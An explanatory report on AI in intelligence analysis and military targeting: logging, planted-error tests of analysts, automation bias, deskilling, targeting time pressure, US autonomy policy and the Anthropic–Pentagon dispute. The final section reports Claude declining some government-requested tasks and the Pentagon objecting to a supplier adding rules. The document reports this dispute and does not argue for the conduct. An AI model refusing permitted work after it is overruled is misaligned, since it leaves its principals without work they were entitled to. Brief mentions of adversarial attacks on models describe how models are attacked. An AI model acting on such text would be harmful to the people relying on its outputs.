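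Britain's best-known public work on the question is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a research report that does not bind the agencies. CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, based it on seven months of research across British intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and government departments. The report examined how agencies should communicate "AI-enriched intelligence" to decision-makers, including whether they are equipped to assess its limitations. The term covers any insight that comes even partly from machine learning or generative AI, so it would include the minister's report as well as one with no human author.

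### How much to record

A stricter proposal would require analysts to record their prompts and mark each contribution as human or machine. These records would be most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose an agency learns in 2027 that its translation model often dropped the word "not" when translating one dialect. It might have to reread thousands of reports unless its records identified the 40 that relied on those translations.

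American rules already require part of this. ICD 505 requires AI systems to be auditable, and agencies must keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. Federal law also requires ODNI to set policies on documenting and auditing AI, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, so a presidential memorandum alone cannot remove that duty. It remains unsettled how much more analysts should record and how much of that record the minister should see.

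Recording each use of a model by hand can be a heavy burden on analysts. An analyst who sends a model 60 requests for one report and takes two minutes to describe each spends two hours on the log. Software can keep the same log automatically. ODNI already has a data format for source citations, partly so that collectors can study how often analysts use their material. ODNI could add fields to that format for the machine's steps.

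The log should record each prompt along with the model's version, the passages it retrieved and its answer, because the same prompt can give a different answer after the agency updates the model or adds reports to the archive. Like a list of the analysts' searches, this log would be valuable to a spy, so it needs at least as much protection as the reports themselves. Agencies should also limit who can open it, because some analysts may avoid asking basic questions if they think a manager will read them.

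The harder objection is that nobody can fully separate the analyst's contributions from the tool's. McMahon expects it to become increasingly difficult to tell what a tool suggested from what the analyst thinks. For example, an analyst might ask a model for five objections to a draft, reject four and rewrite the main judgment because of the fifth. A reviewer could see from the log that the analyst typed every word of the new judgment, but would have to read the whole exchange to learn that the idea came from the model.

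This is a good reason not to print a figure such as "30% AI" on a report. It is a weak reason to keep no record, because agencies can record the order of events even if they cannot measure the model's influence. Suppose an analyst writes down a 30% chance of attack, sees the model's estimate of 12% and settles on 15%. One such case proves little, because a new intercept may have arrived between the analyst's two estimates. After 200 cases, the agency could see how far analysts usually move towards the model's estimate and whether doing so makes them more accurate.

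McMahon would avoid the problem of separation by adding a paragraph to ICD 203. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The paragraph would apply only to judgments, so analysts would not have to account for every program that sorted or translated the data. This limit is sensible, although an unchecked translation that supports a main judgment still belongs in the source line. Independence is hard to enforce if the analyst read the model's draft first, but a reviewer could at least ask the analyst to defend the judgment without the tool open.

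Readers need much less detail than reviewers. NSDPI reported that Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, speaking at the Virginia conference, doubted that many policymakers understand or care about tradecraft. She also warned that officials who find an agency's sources and methods too opaque may turn to their own language models. A page of prompts would not help those officials, and a generic "AI-assisted" label will mean little once almost every report has one. It makes more sense to log everything automatically and print only the machine steps that could change the judgment if wrong.

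An agency could test this before adopting it by giving three groups of officials the same report, with no label for one group, a generic label for another and a specific source line for the third. The report would include an unchecked translation that reverses the meaning of a call. The agency could then count how many officials in each group ask about the translation before making a decision.

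## Checking the machine's work and the analyst's reliance on it

The minister can learn from a source line that a linguist checked a translation, but not whether the linguist would have noticed a mistake. To find out, an agency has to test both how often the software is right on its own and how often analysts are right when they use it. The software's accuracy on its own is weak evidence of how accurate analysts will be with it, because they accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones.

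### The software alone and the analyst with the software

To test the software alone, staff run it on material with known answers and count its errors. The main danger is that the test doesn't resemble the work. Palmieri and colleagues describe two cybersecurity evaluations with opposite results. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 91% right, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. Other researchers had models do the job's actual tasks, such as sorting incoming reports, searching for background and drafting an assessment. No model described complex attackers well enough for analysts to accept the result. Current models are much better, but an agency that plans to use one to summarise intercepts should still test it on that task.

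CETaS recommends a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in British intelligence analysis, with minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency. The programme would cover the software but not how analysts use it.

Analysts can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who copies a mistranslation into a report commits an error of commission, while one who never opens an image because the detector raised no alert commits an error of omission. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide, can be just as harmful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly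 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose an agency wants to test a tool that translates and summarises intercepted calls. It could proceed like this:

1. Linguists choose 100 calls and agree on the correct summary of each.
2. Staff run the tool on all 100 and record its errors, which gives its accuracy alone.
3. They adjust the set so that it contains five wrong summaries, about the rate in daily use. They include the kinds of error that matter most, such as a dropped "not" or the 47th Brigade in place of the 74th.
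4. They randomly assign 60 analysts who know the language to three groups. The control group works without the tool. The second group sees the tool's summary straight away. The third writes a short answer first and then sees the summary.
5. Everyone has the same time to answer the same questions, such as whether the brigade has left its barracks.
6. Staff record each answer, the time it took and whether the analyst opened the original call.

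For the two groups with the tool, the main measures are:

wrong-acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

wrong-rejection rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

Overall accuracy can hide how well an analyst catches the machine's errors. If five of 100 machine summaries are wrong, an analyst who accepts them all is right 95% of the time. A colleague who catches four of the five errors but wrongly rejects five good summaries is right 94% of the time. The colleague scores slightly lower but is much the better choice if a summary that drops a "not" could send a minister a false warning.

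The share of errors has to be realistic. If a third of the summaries were wrong, the analysts would soon become suspicious and check more than they do in their normal work. But a realistic rate means few errors per person. Twenty analysts with five errors each provide 100 chances to accept a wrong summary, and that sample can only estimate how often they do so to within about 10 percentage points either way.

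Dstl found experiments on AI in intelligence analysis less helpful than it had hoped. Few military analysts are free to take part, and nobody knows what would have happened if the analysts had decided differently. Testers can get around the second problem by planting errors in translations and vehicle counts, where they know the right answer, but this doesn't work for judgments such as why a neighbouring country moved its tanks. Dstl has also measured analysts' heart rate, perceived workload and trust in the system. These measures may help explain a result, but they don't show whether an analyst caught an error, because an analyst can feel calm and confident while accepting a mistranslation.

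An agency could also plant errors in daily work, if the software reveals and removes each one before it can reach a report. Analysts would then learn immediately what they had missed.

### How a more accurate tool can give worse results

Suppose analysts check every summary from an older tool because it is often wrong. A newer tool makes far fewer mistakes, so they come to trust it and check only one summary in four. When they check a wrong summary, they notice the error 80% of the time with either tool.

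| Per 1,000 summaries | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 100 | 40 |
| Summaries checked | 1,000 | 250 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 |
| Errors left | 20 | 32 |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy of the tool with the analysts | 98% | 96.8% |

The general relation is:

errors left = tool's errors × (1 − share checked × share of errors noticed in a check)

The newer tool gives better results only if the analysts check more than 62.5% of its summaries. Some decline in checking is still sensible, because a check finds an error about once in 31 tries with the newer tool, compared with once in 12 or 13 with the older one. If each check takes three minutes, the analysts have cut their checking from 50 hours to 12.5. With 31 hours, they could have matched the old error count and still saved 19 hours. The agency can make that choice only if it knows how much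 its analysts check.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also lists becoming less vigilant after many accurate outputs as one way people misjudge AI advice. These findings make the example plausible but don't show how common such cases are. People may miss a larger share of a more accurate tool's errors and still let fewer through in total.

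### Cadets, the public and advice about aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on these biases with people in military training. In May 2025 the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

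Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

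The figures on advice below come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

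So the cadets were about half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. A score of 52% is about what guessing would give, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys, but Kahn and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI.

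Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The numbers don't support this. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which would be roughly 519 easier ones. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but much of the 44% may simply be agreement.

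Cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an algorithm, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary willingness to take advice. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, which is reasonable.

The experiment can't show whether people stop checking a reliable tool, because the advice was often wrong and ten short rounds left little time for trust to build. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission. The participants were students, so a similar study of experienced officers and analysts could give a different result.

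### When people with AI beat the better of the two

An analyst working with software may do worse than the software alone, even if the pair avoids the worst errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of those without it.

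Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. In those, the human-AI pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI, and the new analysis covers almost entirely different studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier review found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was fading. The new results are weak evidence about any particular intelligence task, because they vary widely and mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only small samples.

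Human-AI pairs came closer to outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone when the two did different parts of the task. This supports dividing the work by step, but the studies that divided it may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain more exactly when a human-machine pair can outperform both its members. They consider questions with two possible answers and a person who never departs from an answer that the tool agrees with. The pair does better than either member alone only if the person is right more often than not when overriding the tool, and the tool is right more often than not when the person gives way to it.

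They applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the tool's answer and then decided. The last two columns are calculated from their published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Tool alone | Together | Correct advice rejected after a wrong first answer | Wrong advice accepted after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
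| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

In the last three studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the tool, and the pairs were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the tool was more accurate than both the clinicians and the pairs.

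Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different explanation. The radiologists in the knee study were hardly passive. They overrode the tool 440 times, but were right in only 202 of those cases. In all four failures, clinicians mostly rejected good advice and seldom gave in to bad advice, which looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

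This matters for the precaution of having analysts write down their own view before they see the model's, which makes sense for other reasons. The clinicians worked in that order, and people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. We can't tell from the medical studies whether the order caused the problem, because no group saw the tool's answer first. The third group in the test plan above would help to find out.

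The studies also differ from intelligence work. Five of the seven used simulated AI advice, and the two that used a real tool were both among the successes. A scan has a correct diagnosis that someone can confirm.

People might learn when to override a tool if they found out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 370 results from earlier experiments and found that combining feedback on outcomes with AI explanations was promising. An all-source analyst may wait years for feedback on outcomes, or never get it. Planting errors in a tool's output could provide this feedback the same day, at least for translations and detections.

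### What analysts want explained

Interviews with intelligence staff are better evidence of why they trust a tool than of whether they should. In Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, nine people with experience of American naval intelligence each described an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Whether they could understand the tool was a factor in eight of the nine stories, and its usefulness, the next most common factor, played a part in six.

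In another case from the same research, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft that could not have been there. The software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out, and the sailor didn't know about that setting. The officer in charge nearly called the crew to battle stations, and the team needed almost half the deployment to win back the officer's trust. One sentence about the setting would have helped the sailor, though an explanation of the algorithm's mathematics probably would not have.

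By contrast, a signals collector who knew a tool's weaknesses kept using it to flag things worth checking, but did not rely on it to identify them. A mediocre tool can therefore be useful to someone who knows where it fails.

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 such incidents from across American intelligence and found that trust often depended on other people. In ten cases it rose or fell depending on whether users or subject experts had helped to build the tool. One participant lost trust because the people labelling the training data couldn't answer "I don't know". Another described colleagues who passed a tool's quick figure to their bosses a month or more before the analysts finished their own work. When the analysts' figure differed, those colleagues had to tell their bosses they had been wrong.

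According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the Alan Turing Institute's 2022 study of machine learning in British intelligence analysis found that technical work on explaining models concentrated too much on mathematics. Data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different explanations, and analysts should help test both the models and the screens that display their results.

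*Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, a 2021 report from the British security research centre CREST, describes explanation as a way for people and software to agree on what is relevant. It separates three levels of explanation. In the border case, the first is a cluster of things that tend to occur together, such as fuel convoys and cancelled leave. The second is a belief about why they occur together, for instance that an army about to attack needs both. The third, which CREST calls policy, connects that belief to action, such as sending the minister a warning tonight. This is a useful checklist for designers, but CREST presents it as a framework, not the result of a test on analysts.

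CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves* adds a number. In the researchers' model of decision-making, a person with no other source should accept an AI recommendation only if its confidence is above 94%. That shouldn't become a general rule, because the right threshold depends on the cost of each error:

threshold = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

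A 94% confidence threshold suits a case in which wrongly accepting an output does about 16 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Both thresholds require the tool's confidence scores to match how often it is right.

Most of this research on analysts predates the widespread use of large language models and concerns classifiers, detectors and other tools with a narrow job. Knowing a tool's limits and involving its users are very likely still necessary. Other lessons carry over less well. The signals collector could learn how a single-purpose tool behaved, but a language model has many uses and may behave differently in its next version. It can also write a persuasive reason for a wrong answer, unlike a tool that gives only a confidence score.

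Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI's output came with an explanation. Campagner and colleagues warn that explanations can make people defer more, and prefer information about how reliable a particular output is. Both can be right if the effect depends on what the explanation contains. A link to the sentence in the intercept lets the analyst catch a dropped "not", while a fluent paragraph about why the brigade must have moved might discourage the analyst from looking. An agency can compare the two kinds of explanation in the planted-error test by counting how often analysts accept wrong outputs with each.

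CETaS's 2024 research, which did cover language models, found that senior British officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They were also more willing to rely on AI's findings when sources that did not use AI supported them. Both preferences are sensible, but they are not evidence of how accurate the systems were.

### Whether analysts are losing skills

An analyst who stops translating calls may lose the ability to notice a bad translation. In the earlier example, checking all 1,000 of the newer tool's summaries would leave 8 errors if analysts notice 80% of the mistakes they check. If their skill declines and they notice only half, the same checking would leave 20, so an order to check everything would achieve much less than it appears to.

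The public evidence that this is happening to intelligence analysts seems to consist of personal accounts rather than measurements. In two of Dorton's 30 incidents, participants said colleagues had come to depend on a tool and no longer learned or kept up the knowledge needed to recognise its mistakes. One said of the specialists that "they aren't able to pick out errors". These accounts show that some staff have concrete reasons to worry, but two accounts can't show how common the problem is or whether those colleagues were ever better at recognising mistakes. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill over a longer period.

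Junior analysts, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), based on interviews with six experienced analysts, argues that designers should make sure AI doesn't interfere with how people gain expertise. The precaution is reasonable, but the interviews did not measure what happens to trainees who use AI.

An agency could test over a year whether early use of a translation tool weakens recruits' skills. One group would use the tool from the first day, and another would work mostly by hand for six months before getting it. At the end, both groups would translate some calls without the tool and check translations of others for planted errors. If the first group were worse at translating but just as good at catching mistakes, the loss would matter mainly when the tool is unavailable. If it were also worse at catching mistakes, the agency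 would have a strong reason to delay the tool, even though recruits who work by hand get through fewer calls.

Experienced staff could take a similar test every six months. Staff should compare the scores with those of analysts who use the tool less, because a harder set of calls could otherwise look like a loss of skill.

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, calls for training all-source analysts in AI literacy. Such training could help an analyst guess where a model is likely to fail, but the analyst still needs to know the language and the neighbour's army to see that a particular sentence is wrong.

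### Testing human review itself

Human review is the usual answer to most of these problems. Palmieri and colleagues found that open-source intelligence researchers widely propose it but seldom evaluate it. They still recommend that models help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. This division of work is sensible for now, but "an analyst reviews the output" can mean anything from reading every source to clicking a button to approve it.

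An agency could test what review adds by having analysts check two copies of a set of 1,000 AI summaries with 40 known errors, one in their normal working time and the other with as much time as they wanted. Staff would compare both copies with the unreviewed set and count the errors that reviewers remove, the new ones they introduce and the hours they spend.

Suppose the normal review removes 24 errors and adds 6, leaving 22, while the unhurried review removes 36 and adds 2, leaving 6. In that case the reviewers have the skill but not the time, so a smaller workload would help more than more training. If the unhurried reviewers also left about 20 errors, the agency should check how well they know the language or whether they could open the original calls.

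The agency could have a second model review another copy of the set. If the model catches most of the errors that people catch, analysts can spend their time on the kinds of error it misses. A mock opponent should write some of the planted errors to try to get false claims past the reviewer, because a deliberate deception may be harder to notice than an accidental mistranslation.

Staff should also repeat the test with different time limits. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors with ten minutes per item may catch far fewer with 20 seconds. Such a drop would matter most where operators approve targets quickly.

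## Why analytic systems are kept out of fast tactical decisions

A tool can be good enough for a minister's report and still be unfit to help decide, within a minute, whether to fire at a vehicle. The arguments for exclusion concern outputs that would feed a decision to use force with little independent checking. They are not arguments against all software, or against using intelligence to choose targets, which commanders have always done. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't always apply to another, so each argument needs its own assessment.

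### 72 seconds for each recommendation

Suppose software sends 1,000 target recommendations an hour to a cell of 20 people. Each person gets 50, which leaves at most 72 seconds to review each one. If the software has a precision of 95%, 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

This hypothetical example combines two figures from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco does not say that 20 people would make all 1,000.

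The damage depends on how the cell uses its hour. Suppose a 10-minute check, which includes consulting a second source and searching for civilians nearby, catches 90% of the wrong recommendations, while a 72-second check catches 40%. For simplicity, assume neither check rejects a correct recommendation.

| What the 20 people do | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 for 72 seconds each | 950 | 30 |
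| Check 120 for 10 minutes each and approve the rest unchecked | 950 | about 45 |
| Check 120 for 10 minutes each and drop the rest | 114 | fewer than 1 |

The catch rates are invented, but commanders do face this choice. Getting nearly all the correct targets with careful checks takes about 167 people, which cancels much of the saving in staff.

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target doesn't mean attacking it, and the number of people sharing the work isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate the time spent on each check. Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding.

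Supporters can fairly answer that software may create time for checking. If the staff expect a launcher to stay on a road for 30 minutes, and finding it and matching it to a weapon takes 25 minutes by hand, they have five minutes left to check. Software that does the same work in five minutes leaves them 25. But there is no extra time for checking if the commander uses the 20 minutes saved to pursue more targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, makes a related point in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its observations on a report it had commissioned. The paper cites US Army guidance on "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down to reduce civilian casualties.

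### New places, few examples and an enemy who adapts

In trials with the XVIII Airborne Corps that became public in 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven's software about 60%. Detectors may also do worse if the next war looks different from the past images they learned from. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems.

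These percentages are old, and vision models have improved a great deal since. There seems to be no newer public comparison of soldiers and software on the same images. The recent figure of 5,000 targets a day measures volume, not accuracy. The drop in accuracy from one country to another is still a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure, because a commander needs the figure for the place and time of the operation.

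Engineers can often repair such a drop in performance. According to Probasco, soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. But the repair comes after the system has already performed badly, and it depends on somebody noticing. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that operators can't always see when performance drops. Soldiers can report a tank the software missed only if they saw it themselves.

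Some targets are too rare to train an algorithm on. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to the review of Manson's book, and an agency may have only 30 images of a new launcher. Even if a detector finds the launcher in all 30 fresh test images, it could still miss up to about 10% of launchers in later images, by the same 3 ÷ *n* rule that applies to random looks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that data about combat is scarce, so traditional intelligence methods that draw on context can be more valuable.

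Engineers can add synthetic images, and newer general-purpose models need fewer examples of each object. This helps most with shapes and much less with behaviour, such as how a particular army hides its launchers or which roads families will take out of a town. Probasco and colleagues note that software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys well-understood physical laws, but a prediction of where the enemy will move next has no such basis, and more data can't remove all the uncertainty.

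The enemy also adapts to these systems. The ICRC expects deception in war to make training data obsolete quickly, and notes that attacks on machine-learning models can cause errors that operators don't detect. Analysts can expose decoy launchers by checking for tracks and for deliveries of fuel and food, but this takes hours. A cell with 72 seconds for each recommendation may fire 30 missiles at wooden decoys. The enemy could also deploy enough false targets to double the number of recommendations, which would cut the time for each to 36 seconds.

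A decoy that fools one copy of a detector is likely to fool every copy until engineers learn of it and update them all. People fall for decoys too, and retraining every soldier would probably take longer than updating every detector.

### When nobody can take the decision back

Because a missile strike can't be undone, a commander usually needs to be much more certain than an analyst before accepting a machine's output. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the commander should want at least 99% certainty before firing, so a recommendation that is 95% likely to be right isn't good enough on its own. This threshold is higher if the target will still be there tomorrow, because waiting does less harm, and lower if the target is about to fire on a city.

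*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes how the consequences of an error can depend on whether a human decides what happens next. A system might flag an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons no user could have predicted. A human reviewing the footage can see that the person has no weapon and do nothing. If the same software is in a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself, the mistake may become an attack, and if the weapon has flown out of radio range, there may be no one who can stop it.

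Lost communications also affect analytic tools. If jamming cuts a unit's link at 2 p.m., its map may still show a school as empty at 3 p.m., with no sign that the information is old, even though 200 people have since taken shelter there. A tool should therefore show the age of each piece of information, and a commander can set a maximum age for information used in strikes.

Jamming is also one of the best military arguments for autonomy, because a weapon that needs a radio link is useless when that link is jammed. A compromise is to let the weapon continue only towards a target that a person chose before launch, within a small area and a short time, and otherwise abort. This limits how much can change before impact, but a bus could still drive into the area after the link fails.

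### Verifying the target and weighing civilian harm

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

Software can help with the first half of that comparison, for instance by estimating that four civilians are in a building. Whether harming them would be excessive depends on what the attack would achieve, so the same estimate could have different legal consequences if the target is a launcher about to fire than if it is an empty lorry. The ICRC holds that humans must make these judgments and remain responsible for them. It also thinks relying on a single output from a decision support system is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. The ICRC's readings of the law carry weight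 but don't bind states.

One of its examples is an output that identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank with 85% confidence, labels it a threat and recommends long-range artillery. An operator can compare the identification with the image, but may have no way to examine the threat assessment or the choice of weapon, and automation bias makes a quick approval more likely.

The duty to use available information can also favour using software. A commander hardly takes more care by ignoring a good machine-made map of where civilians are sheltering. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help commanders comply with the law.

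Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, considers which methods are suitable in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. It applies a *Naval Engineers Journal* study of eight AI methods to the Army's targeting cycle, in which staff decide what to attack, detect it, deliver the attack and assess the result. Several methods failed:

- Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, could not justify their targeting solutions. Neither could generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another to spot them. Crifasi calls this a "legal showstopper", because commanders have to answer for necessity and proportionality.
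- Advanced neural networks need large labelled datasets that tactical units often lack.
- Naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies the evidence from separate clues, treats speed, altitude and heading as independent.

The last fault is treating related clues as independent, which also makes a copied report look like new evidence. Suppose low altitude and low speed are each three times as likely for an attack drone as for an airliner. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of a drone by nine. But a low airliner is usually landing, so it is also slow, and the second clue adds almost nothing. The odds should be multiplied by something closer to three, so the software makes a landing airliner look much more like a drone than it should.

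The objection to opaque methods is less consistent, because the same article recommends deep learning for detecting targets, and deep networks are also hard to explain. A better test is whether a person can check the output. An operator can compare the label "tank" with the picture without understanding the network, but can't check a proportionality score that way. Crifasi also warns that a general language model won't grasp that "destroy" in Army doctrine means putting a target out of action for the rest of the mission. This is a weak reason to exclude language models today, since a current model can apply the definition if the staff supply it.

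### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses the same wording. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It sets no minimum time for that judgment. A tool that recommends a target for a person to approve can fall outside the definition, even if the person has only 72 seconds to decide. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

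The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025), covers waivers of the directive in section 1061 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). The Pentagon must now tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration (Emerging Technology Observatory). Congress therefore learns of an exception only after the Pentagon has made it. The act also creates a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI (Institute for Law & AI).

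American policy is moving towards more autonomy. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

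The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. No update appears to be public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for that work.

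### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

A supplier can also restrict how its software is used. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had still been part of targeting support despite Anthropic's limits, and Manson names it among the models in the Maven Smart System.

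The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a model that might refuse to work in a battle. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude had declined some tasks that government users requested, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether their contract allowed the model's use in an overseas operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also objected to a private company inserting its opinions into the chain of command. On this view, the law and the government decide how the armed forces may fight, and a contractor should not add rules.

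Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The company also argues that the government punished it for its public views. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

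On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and blocked the wider federal ban. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority held that this law doesn't require a hostile motive and that the Pentagon's worry about reliability was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

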